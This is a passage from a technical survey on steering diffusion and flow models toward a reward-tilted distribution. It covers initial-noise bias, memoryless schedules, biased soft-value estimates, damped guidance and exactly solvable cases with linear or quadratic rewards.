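| 0 | N(1.33, 0.33) | −0.78 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | N(1.20, 0.34) | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | N(1.00, 0.375) | −1.38 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | N(0.67, 0.50) | −2.28 | 0.71 |
| 1 | N(0, 1) | −5.00 | 3.12 |

In this example, a constant noise level σ gives ψ = exp(−πσ²/2), so ψ is ½ when σ is about 0.66 and 0.21 when σ = 1. The effect is small when the dependence is weak and grows quickly once ψ passes one half.

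The bias is toward under-correction, so the mean stops short of the tilt's mean and the variance stays too large. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that this happens in every direction for every Gaussian base whenever ψ is above 0. They also note that this bias works against that of plug-in estimates, which over-correct, so a sampler with both errors can look better than it would with only one.

For other rewards, fixed-noise training usually under-corrects, but not always. With fixed noise, the maximum of the objective is E[log h_0(X_0)], which by Jensen's inequality is at most log Z, the maximum for the tilt. Their derivatives with respect to λ are the two expected rewards, so fixed-noise training cannot have a higher expected reward than the tilt when averaged over all reward scales from 0 to λ. At a single λ, it occasionally can. For example, suppose one of two equally likely starts always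 gives reward 1, and the other gives reward 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.9, the expected reward is 1.435 with fixed-noise training and 1.428 under the tilt.

### Learning the starting noise

The most direct remedy is to train the distribution of starts as well. Let ν be that distribution. Tang shows that the path KL then splits into two parts,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(ν‖p_0) + E_Q[∫_0^1 ½‖u‖² dt],

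and that the optimization splits in the same way. The first step finds the best control from every start, which achieves the value log h_0(x_0). The second step chooses ν to maximize E_ν[log h_0] − KL(ν‖p_0). This is the original fine-tuning problem again, with noise in place of pictures and log h_0 in place of the reward, so the solution is ν* = p_0h_0/Z. Multiplying ν* by the optimal distribution of trajectories from each start cancels h_0, and the finished samples follow the tilt exactly.

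Tang also bounds the error from using the wrong starts. If the control is perfect, the total variation distance between the finished samples and the tilt is at most √(KL(ν‖ν*)/2). This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. In the two-start example, when sampling starts from A and B equally often, the bound is 0.26 and the actual distance is 0.23.

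Uehara and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called ELEGANT. It first generates samples from the base model and fits a network that predicts the soft value from the starting noise. It then trains a second diffusion, which begins from a single fixed point, to produce the reweighted starts. Finally, it fine-tunes the main model from those starts. Each stage adds error. In the first stage, the exponentiated reward is numerically unstable when λ is large, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the plain reward instead. This gives the right answer only if the random part of the reward has the same distribution for every start. That condition fails in the two-start example, where the soft value exceeds λ times the average reward by 0.06 for A and by 0.12 for B.

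In a test on short DNA sequences, where the true binding activity was known, ELEGANT reached a true reward of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 0.76 for training without a penalty. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the learned starts, because the methods differ in other ways. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that the approach moves the tilting into the starting distribution, which needs an extra model.

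That objection has less force when the sampler is deterministic, because the starting noise can then do all the work. Let g be the function that turns noise z into a picture g(z), and reweight the noise as

ν*(z) = p_0(z) exp(λr(g(z))) / Z.

For any bounded function f of the picture,

E_{ν*}[f(g(z))] = E_{p_0}[f(g(z)) exp(λr(g(z)))]/Z = E_p[f(x) exp(λr(x))]/Z = E_{p*}[f(x)].

The middle step holds because g(z) follows the base distribution when z is Gaussian. Pictures made from the reweighted noise therefore follow the tilt exactly, with the generator unchanged. The proof doesn't require g to be invertible or r to have a gradient. In the running example, the ODE returns every sample to its starting value, so the right noise distribution is N(4/3, 1/3).

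Om, Sim and colleagues (2025) use this identity, which they credit to Venkatraman and colleagues, in *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization*. They argue that the target is often smoother over noise than over finished samples. When the tilt has separate peaks with flat regions between them, the corresponding noise distribution can be much easier to learn.

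*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity to generators that need only one to five steps. Its method, Noise Policy Optimization, freezes the generator and trains a small flow model to turn Gaussian noise into noise that leads to higher-reward outputs. With the one-step image generator SD-Turbo, the method raised an aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.46, but the time per image rose from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Picking the best of 32 images reached 6.57 but took 2.51 seconds. On protein structures, direct fine-tuning with the reinforcement-learning method Flow-GRPO left no structure that a designed amino-acid sequence could realize. The noise method retained many more such structures and raised the reward further.

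The results support keeping the generator frozen, but they don't establish that the trained noise distribution is correct. Shin and colleagues replace the KL divergence between noise distributions with a squared difference in velocities that drops the proper time weighting. They also use a likelihood ratio that they call a heuristic surrogate. The identity is exact for the ideal noise distribution, which the trained network only approximates.

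### A schedule that forgets the start

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias without learning anything about the starts. If X_0 and X_1 are independent under the base sampler, every start has the same expected exponentiated reward, so h_0 equals Z everywhere and the factor 1/h_0 is a constant. They call such a sampler memoryless. For the straight-line mixture, their memoryless noise schedule is

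σ_t² = 2(1−t)/t.

Dandapanthula and Boffi give a short proof that it works. The velocity can be written as v(x,t) = x/t + ((1−t)/t)∇log p_t(x), so the drift of the noisy sampler is

x/t + ((1−t)/t + σ_t²/2)∇log p_t(x).

Now run the sampler backward, from pictures to noise. The standard formula for reversing a diffusion gives the backward drift

−x/t − ((1−t)/t − σ_t²/2)∇log p_t(x).

The memoryless schedule makes the bracket zero. The remaining terms shrink the picture toward zero and add Gaussian noise, and they don't depend on the data distribution. Starting from a given picture X_1, the process has mean tX_1 and variance (1−t)² at time t. At t = 0 the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 for every picture, so the starting noise carries no information about X_1.

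The paper's abstract says that training must use this specific schedule, but its theorems show that every memoryless schedule gives the tilt if the tuned model keeps using the same noisy sampler. For the straight-line mixture, a schedule is memoryless exactly when the integral of σ_t² near t = 0 is infinite. A noise level of σ_t² = c/t near the start satisfies this condition for any positive c, while any bounded noise level fails it. With a bounded noise level, an individual reward can still avoid the bias if the expected exponentiated reward is the same from every starting point, but no bounded noise level gives the tilt for every reward.

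The particular schedule 2(1−t)/t is also necessary for running the tuned model with a different amount of noise. This matters in practice because most current image generators sample without noise. A sampler with another noise level uses the conversion formula from the first section to compute the score from the tuned network's velocity, and that formula is valid only if the velocity belongs to a model of noised data.

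The bridges explain why the conversion works under this schedule. The memoryless optimum draws x_1 from the tilt and keeps the base model's distribution of trajectories ending at x_1. Given x_1, those trajectories have mean tx_1 and variance (1−t)² at time t, as in pretraining. The tuned sampler is therefore the one that pretraining on data drawn from the tilt would have produced. Its velocity and score are consistent with each other, so sampling with any noise level, including zero, gives the correct final distribution. In the running example, the tuned model without noise sends each x_0 to 4/3 + x_0/√3, which is the deterministic sampler from the end of the first section. Other memoryless schedules lead to different intermediate distributions, so the conversion fails for them.

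Deploying a different sampler from the one used in training can make an existing bias worse. Suppose a developer trains the running example with constant noise of 0.66, reaches the optimum N(1, 0.375) and then samples without noise. Numerical integration of the tuned velocity gives about N(0.87, 0.40), and the KL error rises from 0.17 to about 0.34. Dandapanthula and Boffi state their Gaussian formula for a deterministic guided sampler, but their proof computes the distribution for the noisy one. The two samplers' distributions agree only when the schedule is memoryless.

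The schedule also determines the right penalty. Changing the network's velocity by Δv changes the drift by 2Δv, because the score term also depends on the velocity. The path KL is then the integral of (t/(1−t))‖Δv‖², so a given change adds little to the penalty near the noise and much more near the finished picture. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues build their adjoint matching algorithm on this objective. They also show that the original noisy diffusion sampler, DDPM, is memoryless in the limit of small steps. Fine-tuning with that sampler therefore avoids most of the bias, even if the developer doesn't know about it.

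### Starting from a single state

If a sampler starts every trajectory at the same state, there is no starting noise to reweight. The function h_0 then takes only one value, Z, and the path objective gives the exact tilt. Zhao and colleagues assumed such a start in the proof in the previous section. Uehara and colleagues use the same fact when they generate the reweighted noise from a fixed point.

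Masked diffusion models for text work this way. They begin with every token hidden and reveal tokens over several steps, so all the randomness comes after the start. The derivation above used only conditioning and the chain rule, which also hold for discrete steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that ordinary language models avoid the bias too, because their outputs don't depend on any initial noise.

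Randomness that training cannot adjust could still bring the bias back. Many masked models choose at random which position to reveal next, and fine-tuning changes only the token probabilities. If the base model is perfectly consistent, the choice of position is independent of the finished text and causes no bias. A real model may generate somewhat different texts for different orders, and then some orders have higher expected reward than others, just as some starting points do.

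### Is the early noise worth its cost?

The memoryless schedule is infinite at t = 0. Dandapanthula and Boffi say that this makes it numerically unstable and that practitioners use other schedules for this reason. With steps of size h, though, the sampler adds noise with a variance of about 2/k at time t = kh, which is finite however small the steps are. But the simple update rule is inaccurate at first. If it starts at t = h with a state of variance 1, the first update produces a variance of about 2, and after k updates the variance is still about 1 + 1/k.

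An obvious compromise is to leave out the noise until some small time ε and follow the memoryless schedule from then on. The Gaussian formula gives the remaining dependence on the start as

ψ = ε²s² / ((1−ε)² + ε²s²).

In the running example, ε = 0.1 gives ψ = 0.012 and a KL error below 0.0001. The compromise is much worse where the data vary widely, and the same ε gives ψ = 0.55 along a direction with standard deviation 10. In images, the directions with the largest variance are typically coarse features such as overall brightness, so a cutoff that looks harmless on average may leave the bias in the picture's composition.

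The same calculation covers methods that tune only the last part of the trajectory to save computation. If the sampler is memoryless but follows the base model until time τ, the state X_τ plays the role of the starting noise, and the formula holds with τ in place of ε. Tuning only the second half of the running example gives ψ = ½, so the result is again N(1, 0.375).

In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) train with the deterministic sampler that flow models normally use and penalize the change in velocity, squared or raised to a higher power. They acknowledge that this doesn't produce the exact tilt, but argue that avoiding the extreme early noise makes training converge much faster.

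Their experiments with SiT-XL/2, an image generator with 675 million parameters, support part of this argument. The team trained on one model of human preferences and also evaluated the results with another, ImageReward, on which the base model scored −0.66. Training on all 50 sampling steps raised the score to 0.19 with the deterministic sampler and −0.08 with the stochastic one. Training on only the last 10 raised it further, to 0.45 and 0.49 respectively, so the deterministic sampler had an advantage only when training included the early steps. Both samplers took almost the same time per update in each setting. Adding a fourth-power penalty then raised the deterministic version's score to 0.57. These scores don't measure distance from the tilt.

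In deterministic training, a finite penalty on the velocity discourages moving each sample away from where the base model would have put it. It can't be the path KL, which would be infinite without noise. Each start goes to the single endpoint that best balances this penalty against the reward. With the squared penalty, the exact solution to the running example sends a start x_0 to (x_0 + 2c)/(1 + c), where c grows with the strength of the reward. Setting c = 2 gives the tilt's mean of 4/3, but the variance is 1/9 instead of 1/3. The samples are therefore too concentrated, whereas training with too little noise under the path KL leaves them too spread out. Guo and colleagues report more diversity with this method than with DRaFT and ReFL, which optimize the reward directly. The penalty is therefore useful, although in this example it keeps less of the base model's variety than the tilt would.

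## How soft values are estimated and where the estimates go wrong

The memoryless schedule makes every starting point equally promising, but trajectories soon separate. A sampler that aims at the tilt has to know which noisy states lead to high rewards. The soft value function, introduced above for t = 0, measures this at any time t:

U_t(x) = log E[exp(λr(X_1)) | X_t = x].

The expectation is over the finished samples that the base model could still produce from the noisy state x. At t = 1 the soft value is λr(x).

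Guidance and fine-tuning both need the gradient of the soft value function (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026, *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*). Guidance estimates it at every sampling step, while fine-tuning trains it into the model's weights. Nobody can compute the gradient exactly for a real image model, and the usual estimates have errors that do not average out.

### Why the gradient is the exact correction

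Consider one step of the noisy base sampler, from a state x at time t to a state y at time t+h. The tilt gives each trajectory the weight exp(λr(X_1)). Averaged over everything that can happen after y, this weight is exp(U_{t+h}(y)), so the reweighted step has the distribution

P*(y|x) = P(y|x) exp(U_{t+h}(y) − U_t(x)).

These probabilities add up to 1 because exp(U_t(x)) = E[exp(U_{t+h}(X_{t+h})) | X_t = x], which is called the soft Bellman equation. Over a small step, U is nearly linear in y. Multiplying a Gaussian density of variance σ_t²h by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean by σ_t²h∇U_t(x) and doesn't change its variance. Dividing this shift by h gives σ_t²∇U_t(x), the drift correction from the previous section. Probabilists call this change the Doob h-transform, after the function h_t = exp(U_t).

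A deterministic sampler needs half as much. Under the memoryless schedule, the reweighted states at time t have density proportional to p_t exp(U_t), so their score exceeds the base score by ∇U_t. Taking out the injected noise removes σ_t²/2 times the new score from the drift, and the velocity becomes

v*(x,t) = v(x,t) + ((1−t)/t)∇U_t(x).

Potaptchik and colleagues use an equivalent form that needs no derivatives:

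v*(x,t) − v(x,t) = (E*[X_1 | X_t = x] − E[X_1 | X_t = x]) / (1−t),

where E* weights each possible finished sample by its exponentiated reward. The base sampler heads for the average of the pictures it could still produce, and the corrected sampler heads for their reward-weighted average.

In the running example, with base N(0,1), reward −(x−2)² and λ = 1, the finished samples reachable from x have distribution N(m, s_t²), with m = tx/(t² + (1−t)²) and s_t² = (1−t)²/(t² + (1−t)²). Up to a term that doesn't depend on x,

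U_t(x) = −(m−2)²/(1 + 2s_t²).

The denominator falls from 3 at the start to 2 halfway and 1 at the end. The larger early values weaken the correction while the outcome is uncertain, because a state with a poor average outcome may still lead to some good outcomes.

### Why the soft value is hard to estimate

Suppose that from some noisy state, one finished picture in a hundred has exp(λr) = 1,000 and the rest have exp(λr) = 1. The average is 10.99, so the soft value, which is the logarithm of that average, is 2.40. The rare picture contributes 91% of the average. If we estimate the soft value from eight sampled pictures, 92% of the time none of them is the rare kind and the estimate is 0. If exactly one is, the estimate is 4.84. The mean of the estimate is 0.38, far below the true 2.40, and we would need 69 samples for an even chance of including a rare picture.

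The estimate falls short on average because it is the logarithm of a sample average. By Jensen's inequality, its mean is below U_t(x), the logarithm of the true average. With one sample, the mean is λE[r(X_1) | X_t = x], which is λ times the expected reward. It rises toward U_t(x) as the number of samples grows. For small λ, the gap at one sample is about half the variance of λr among the pictures reachable from x.

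Only the gradient of the estimated soft value matters, so an error of the same size at every x would do no harm. But the error usually changes with x because the variance does. In the running example, the variance is larger for states far from the peak, so the one-sample estimate underestimates their soft values by more, and the sampler pulls them toward the peak too strongly.

### Scoring one predicted picture

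The estimate that needs the least computation is λ times the reward of the average clean image E[X_1 | X_t = x], which the denoiser already provides. The average's reward can be far from the rewards of the possible outcomes. If a state leads to −3 or 3 with equal probability and the reward is the square of the outcome, the average outcome is 0 and has reward 0, although both possible outcomes have reward 9. With images, the average of several sharp images is blurry. The problem is worst at high noise, when many different images remain possible.

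*Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) compares two ways of estimating values in a diffusion model for DNA sequences: single predictions and full rollouts, which continue sampling to the end. The single predictions are clearly biased even in the last stages of sampling. Averaging over more sampled sequences brings the estimate closer to the rollout value.

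Soft Q-learning might avoid this problem. A soft Q-function gives the value of a proposed step, which here is the soft value of the state it leads to, because the reward arrives only at the end. A developer could use the soft Bellman equation to learn this function backward from the last step, but *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) replaces it with the reward of the predicted clean sample, multiplied by a discount factor for every remaining step. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) also approximates the solution of the recursion instead of solving it. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) find in *Reward Score Matching* that this second method inherits the bias of the predicted clean sample. Discounting weakens the reward signal at noisy steps, where the prediction is least reliable, but a discounted value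 is no longer the soft value of the original objective.

### Sampling several finished pictures

The plug-in estimate is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over k finished samples drawn from the current state. It converges to the soft value as k grows. The difficulty is the amount of compute it needs, because a straightforward implementation performs k complete sampling runs at every step of the main run.

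Gourabathina and colleagues save computation by making previews in a few coarse denoising steps. Their guidance method runs several trajectories in parallel and uses the previews to decide which to copy and which to drop. With four trajectories on the image generator SDXL, the method scored 69.4 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts. A similar method that uses one-step predictions scored 61.4. The previews raised the number of denoiser evaluations from 800 to 928 but halved the number of reward evaluations. Some of the gain in score may come from the adaptive reward scale, which the other method lacks.

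A Meta Flow Map removes most of this computation. The network takes a noisy state and some fresh noise and, in one step, outputs a random draw from the finished pictures reachable from that state. Ordinary one-step generators can't do this because they return a single picture for each state. For each noisy state, a separate flow carries Gaussian noise to the reachable pictures, and Potaptchik and colleagues train one network to jump to the end of all these flows. On ImageNet, guidance with a single trajectory beat choosing the best of 1,000 samples under several rewards, with far less computation. The faster sampler makes a larger k practical, but taking the logarithm still biases the estimate for any given k.

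The size and direction of the bias also depend on how the method turns samples into a gradient. If the reward and the sampler are differentiable, the method can differentiate the plug-in estimate directly. With one sample, the result is on average the gradient of the expected reward, which is too strong in the running example. Without derivatives, the method can use the weighted-average formula. With one sample, that sample has weight 1 whatever its reward, so the correction is zero on average.

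*Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a Gaussian base and the reward r(x) = x. Differentiating the plug-in estimate gives the right answer for any k, because every sample has the same reward gradient. The derivative-free estimate, written in REINFORCE form, has a large bias on the same problem. A test with few samples can therefore show too much or too little guidance, depending on the estimator.

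### Learning the value in advance

A developer can avoid the logarithm of a small sample by training a network on many examples first. Among all functions f, the one that minimizes

E[(f(X_t,t) − exp(λr(X_1)))²]

is f = exp(U_t). The network averages the exponentiated rewards during training and takes the logarithm only afterward. Under the memoryless schedule, training pairs are cheap, since adding noise to a finished base sample produces a correctly distributed X_t. Rare high rewards still cause trouble because they dominate the squared error.

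Even a close fit to exp(U_t) can have an inaccurate gradient. An error of ε·sin(x/ε²) never exceeds ε, but its slope reaches 1/ε. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob’s Matching*, by Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), penalizes the network's gradient in the regression. They prove convergence rates for both the function and its gradient, and their method doesn't need the reward's gradient.

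*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* avoids the exponential instead. It joins the early layers of a frozen diffusion model, which can process noisy images, to the later layers of a pretrained reward model. It uses a linear fit to find the layers whose features match best, then adapts the connection with a short training run. For one pair of models, this took about ten hours on a single GPU. The resulting value network made a standard guidance method 3.7 times faster and the fine-tuning method DiffusionNFT 2.3 times faster.

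This network predicts the expected reward, not the soft value. The paper reports that training was more stable this way and shows that the two quantities agree to leading order in the reward scale. The first term the network omits is half the variance of λr, which the one-sample plug-in also omits. For a smooth reward, a perfectly trained network of this kind would therefore have the same gradient as the average one-sample plug-in estimate.

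### How far the one-sample estimate overshoots

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the consequences for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward. They show that as the sampling steps shrink, the random errors in the estimated gradients cancel along the trajectory, and only the mean of the estimates affects the result. In the running example, the mean of the one-sample gradient is the exact gradient multiplied by 1 + 2s_t², so it is three times the exact gradient at the start and twice the exact gradient halfway through.

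For a base N(0,s²) and the reward −(x−a)², Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the deterministic guided sampler exactly. With z = s√λ, the finished samples are Gaussian with

mean a·√π·z·exp(−z²)·erfi(z) and variance s²exp(−2z²),

where erfi is the imaginary error function. The tilt has variance s²/(1+2z²), which shrinks much more slowly as λ grows. The mean passes the reward's own maximum once λs² exceeds about 0.854.

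In the running example, λs² = 1, and the samples end near N(2.15, 0.135), with a KL error of 1.16 from the tilt. Their expected reward is much higher than the tilt's, but their regularized objective is −3.04, which is worse than the −2.33 from simply moving the base to the tilt's mean. The overshoot comes entirely from the estimate, because the reward is a smooth parabola with no adversarial examples.

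| Correction | Finished samples | Expected reward | KL from result to tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | N(1.33, 0.33) | −0.78 | 0.00 |
| One-sample plug-in, deterministic sampler | N(2.15, 0.135) | −0.16 | 1.16 |
| One-sample plug-in, memoryless noisy sampler | N(1.73, 0.245) | −0.32 | 0.26 |
| Flow map reward guidance | N(1.91, 0.002) | −0.01 | 2.60 |
| One-sample plug-in with λ lowered to 0.44, deterministic sampler | N(1.33, 0.41) | −0.86 | 0.01 |

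The sampler matters because an inexact correction breaks the relation between the score and the velocity. Solving the same linear equations with memoryless noise gives less overshoot. Flow map reward guidance follows the base ODE to its single endpoint and differentiates the reward there. It never overshoots the peak in this setting, but it removes almost all of the variety. Because the reward here is quadratic, scoring the posterior mean has the same average gradient as the one-sample plug-in and gives exactly the same results.

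The table leaves out the initial value bias, which acts in the opposite direction.

Taking more samples has a limited effect in the tails. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k samples moves the resulting distribution by at most a constant times √log k in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. To compute this distance, one rearranges one distribution into the other so that the largest distance any sample moves is as small as possible, and takes that largest distance. Two Gaussians with different variances are infinitely far apart by this measure, so no finite k produces the running example's tilt exactly.

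Near the centre, a few more samples can still improve the estimate a lot, even though the √log k bound limits how far the distribution can move. At t = 0, the exact correction to the velocity is 1.33. The estimated correction averages 4 with one sample and roughly 1.7 with eight.

### Damping the reward

If the estimate is too strong by a known factor, the sampler can divide by it. For a base with variance s² in every direction, Dandapanthula and Boffi replace λ by

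λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λs_t²), with s_t² = s²(1−t)² / ((1−t)² + t²s²).

In the running example this starts at 1/3 and rises to 1, and the one-sample estimate then produces the tilt exactly with no extra computation. A smaller constant λ can't produce the tilt exactly, but the last row of the table shows how close it comes in one dimension.

Real data vary more in some directions than in others, and no single s works for all of them. Suppose the running example has another direction with base variance 4. The tilt's variance there is 0.44, but the undamped estimate shrinks it to 0.001. Damping with s = 1 gives 0.12, and the constant λ of 0.44 gives 0.11. Both are large improvements but still much too narrow. Dandapanthula and Boffi treat s as a setting to tune for images, so the exactness of the Gaussian case doesn't carry over.

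They tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. When the reward was brightness inside a circle, undamped guidance brightened the area by removing a welder, while damped guidance kept him. When the reward was blueness, undamped guidance removed an artist and his candles and washed out a fox's orange fur. Damped guidance kept these details and still made the pictures very blue. When the reward was ImageReward, undamped guidance left out the split in a prompt for a scene split in two, while damped guidance included it.

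These comparisons used four images per condition. Using eight samples per step raised the time per image from 11–23 seconds to 37–76 seconds, while damping added no time. The images support damping as a practical remedy, but they don't establish that its samples are close to the tilt. The sampler rescaled every estimated gradient to unit length and applied guidance at only five of 28 steps, so its λ no longer means what it does in the formula. With λ = 100 and s = 0.1, damping also keeps the scale below 37 until t = 0.8. Part of its benefit may therefore come from weaker guidance overall, so the lower constant scales that Dandapanthula and Boffi also ran are an important comparison.

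### Choosing between separate modes

Correct behaviour within one cluster of pictures, or mode, does not ensure the right balance between clusters. Dandapanthula and Boffi take two equally likely Gaussian modes centred at μ and −μ, and a reward that is R higher for positive samples than for negative ones. The tilt gives the positive side a probability of

1/(1 + e^(−λR)).

Differentiated plug-in guidance leaves the chance of ending on the positive side at 1/2 for every finite k. The reward is flat everywhere except at the step, so each sampled picture contributes a gradient of zero. The exact soft value is averaged over pictures before being differentiated, so it has a nonzero gradient, since moving the noisy state changes the chance of ending on the positive side.

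Best-of-n sampling generates n complete samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. It returns a negative sample only if all n are negative, so the probability of a positive result is 1 − 2^(−n). This equals the tilt's probability only when λR = log(2^n − 1), which is 1.10 for n = 2 and 1.95 for n = 3. At λR = 1.5, the tilt gives 0.818, while best-of-2 gives 0.75 and best-of-3 gives 0.875. As n increases, the best-of-n probability approaches 1, whatever λ the developer intended.

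With λR = 5, the tilted distribution puts 99.3% of its probability on the positive side. In a simulation, one-sample guidance reached that side 50.2% of the time, best-of-4 93.1%, and best-of-8 99.6%.

The value of exactly 1/2 depends on the reward being a step function. With a smooth bump as the reward, plug-in guidance did move trajectories toward the better mode. Dandapanthula and Boffi argue that a distant mode still has too little influence, because samples drawn from a noisy state usually stay in the nearest mode. This argument is weaker early in sampling, when a state can still lead to either mode.

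Another test for the effect, on FLUX.1, used a vision-language model to judge whether each image clearly showed a neon sign with the word "ECLIPSE". The figures are the judge's mean probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One-sample plug-in | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Eight-sample plug-in | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
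| Damped one-sample plug-in | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

One-sample guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise, so "reward hacking" doesn't describe this failure well. Choosing among several images helped every method and almost removed the differences between them. This is consistent with the claim that the starting noise largely determines whether the sign will be readable, though the uncertainty on the single-image scores is as large as 0.10.

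Derivative-free estimates can detect a step in the reward, since they only compare the rewards of samples. Takakura and colleagues use one in a method they call steepest guidance, which follows the gradient of the expected reward. They can estimate this gradient without bias because the expected reward involves no logarithm. On two modes at −3 and 3 with a step of height 10, steepest guidance chose the correct mode, while a finite-sample estimate of the exact correction sometimes failed to. The shape of the resulting distribution was still wrong, as the running example would suggest, because the expected reward is not the soft value.

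The regularized version adds a pull toward the base distribution and extra noise. At each time t, these additions push the samples toward a density proportional to p_t(x)exp(λE[r(X_1) | X_t = x]). At t = 1, the expected reward equals the actual reward, so this density becomes the tilt. The method approaches the tilt if the samples settle quickly enough at each noise level, and it came close in the two-mode test. On FLUX.1, the unregularized version raised ImageReward from 0.05 to 1.66 for a prompt about a lion, while an estimate of the exact correction reached 0.45. The higher score isn't evidence that the unregularized version approximates the tilt better, because even its ideal correction overshoots in the Gaussian case.

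### From guidance to fine-tuning

Dandapanthula and Boffi test guidance and leave preference fine-tuning for future work. Lee and colleagues connect the two by showing that many fine-tuning methods, including ReFL, DRaFT, Adjoint Matching and several forms of policy gradient, amount to training the network's score to match the base score plus an estimate of ∇U_t. A network trained this way learns the average of its targets, so random errors in the targets cancel over many training examples, but the network learns any bias in them.

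A developer who fine-tunes on one-sample plug-in gradients computed from the frozen base model will therefore get the overshoot shown in the table, even with a perfect network and unlimited training. In the running example, the tuned model produces N(2.15, 0.135) when it samples without noise and N(1.73, 0.245) when it samples with memoryless noise. Damping the targets would correct the overshoot, as it does in guidance. If the reward is a step function, the targets computed by differentiating it are zero, so training doesn't change the model.

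Fine-tuning has an option that guidance of a frozen model lacks, because it can draw samples from the model it is training. For a differentiable reward and sampler, write X_1(x) for the finished sample as a function of the current state, with the later base noise held fixed. Differentiating the soft value gives

∇U_t(x) = E[exp(λr(X_1)) ∇λr(X_1(x))] / E[exp(λr(X_1))].

The estimate is an ordinary average of reward gradients over outcomes from the tilted distribution. Once the model matches that distribution, it produces those outcomes itself, so the estimate needs no exponential weights or logarithm. Until then, the average is over outcomes from the wrong distribution, but the error shrinks as the model improves.

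Lee and colleagues describe policy-gradient estimates from complete rollouts as unbiased. They are unbiased for the gradient of the expected reward under the tuned model, but the soft value also subtracts the KL penalty for the remaining steps. Halfway through the running example, the gradient of the expected reward under the tilted distribution is only half of what the exact correction requires. A method that scores rollouts by reward alone, without counting the later KL penalties, therefore gets too weak a signal at the optimum.

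They also compared estimators with the exact answer on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. One-step predictions were badly biased at high noise, and complete rollouts needed many more samples to become accurate. When computation was limited, a short lookahead often had a lower total error than a complete rollout, and subtracting the mean reward reduced the error without a drawback. Total error is a reasonable measure for guidance, which may use only a few large steps. In fine-tuning, the random part of the error mainly affects how long training takes, while the bias determines the final result.

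## Which tilts can be sampled efficiently at all

Better estimates of the soft value would remove the errors in the previous section, but they may take too long to compute. For some rewards, no fast algorithm can sample from the tilt even if the base model is perfect, unless widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. For others, an exact formula makes estimates unnecessary. "Fast" here means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, mainly the dimension d.

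### A perfect base model

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) idealizes the base model as an oracle that returns the exact score ∇log p_t(x) at any point x and time t. An algorithm can query this oracle and is given the reward function and a bound C on the distance of every base sample from the origin.

The algorithm has to produce samples whose distribution is close to the tilt in Wasserstein-2 distance. This distance is defined like the ∞-Wasserstein distance from the previous section, but it uses the root-mean-square distance moved instead of the largest. In this setting, sampling from the base itself takes time polynomial in d, C and the inverse of the allowed error.

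Rejection sampling works for every tilt with a bounded reward, though often slowly. It draws x from the base, keeps it with probability exp(λ[r(x) − r_max]), and otherwise draws again. The samples it keeps follow the tilt exactly. On average, it needs at most e^(λR) draws per accepted sample, where R is again the gap between the highest and lowest reward. A tilt can therefore be hard to sample only if λR grows with the size of the problem.

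The number of draws rejection sampling needs often grows with dimension. For example, if the base is uniform on the corners of the cube {−1,1}^d with d = 100, the reward is the sum of the coordinates, and λ = 1, rejection sampling keeps about one draw in 4 × 10²⁴. But this tilt is easy to sample another way, because the reward is linear.

### Linear rewards

Let r(x) = ⟨b,x⟩ for some vector b, and write p*_t for the distribution of tX_1 + (1−t)X_0 when X_1 comes from the tilt. Moitra and colleagues prove a lemma that, in the notation used here, reads

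∇log p*_t(x) = λb/t + ∇log p_t(x + ((1−t)²/t)λb).

The score of the noised tilt is the base score at a shifted point, plus a vector that doesn't depend on x. To prove this, write the density of the noised tilt as an integral over clean samples y:

p*_t(x) ∝ ∫ p(y) exp(λ⟨b,y⟩ − ‖x − ty‖²/(2(1−t)²)) dy.

Completing the square turns the exponent into

λ⟨b,x⟩/t − ‖x + ((1−t)²/t)λb − ty‖²/(2(1−t)²)

plus a constant. The first term doesn't involve y, so it comes out of the integral. What remains is the base density p_t at the shifted point. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the lemma.

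A sampler can replace the base score with this formula and otherwise run as usual, with one score evaluation per step. The running-time bound doesn't depend on λ or b, so the cube example takes one ordinary sampling run. Under the memoryless schedule, subtracting the base score from the formula gives the exact gradient of the soft value, so no finished samples are needed to compute it.

*GLASS Flows* (2025) had already used a similar idea, evaluating a pretrained denoiser at a transformed input and time. These methods work because a noisy image is evidence about the clean one. Its log-likelihood, as a function of the clean image y, is a linear term minus a multiple of ‖y‖². A linear reward changes only the linear term, so adding one has the same effect as observing a different noisy image.

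McDonald (2026), in *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions*, extends the lemma to rewards that also subtract a multiple of ‖x‖². These rewards change the quadratic term too, which has the same effect as observing the image at a lower noise level. For the reward −c‖x−a‖², the sampler at time t uses the base denoiser at the later time t' that satisfies

(t'/(1−t'))² = (t/(1−t))² + 2λc.

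The running example belongs to this class. At t = 0, the formula gives t' = 0.59 and a shifted input of 1.17. The base denoiser returns 4/3 at that time and input, which is the tilt's mean.

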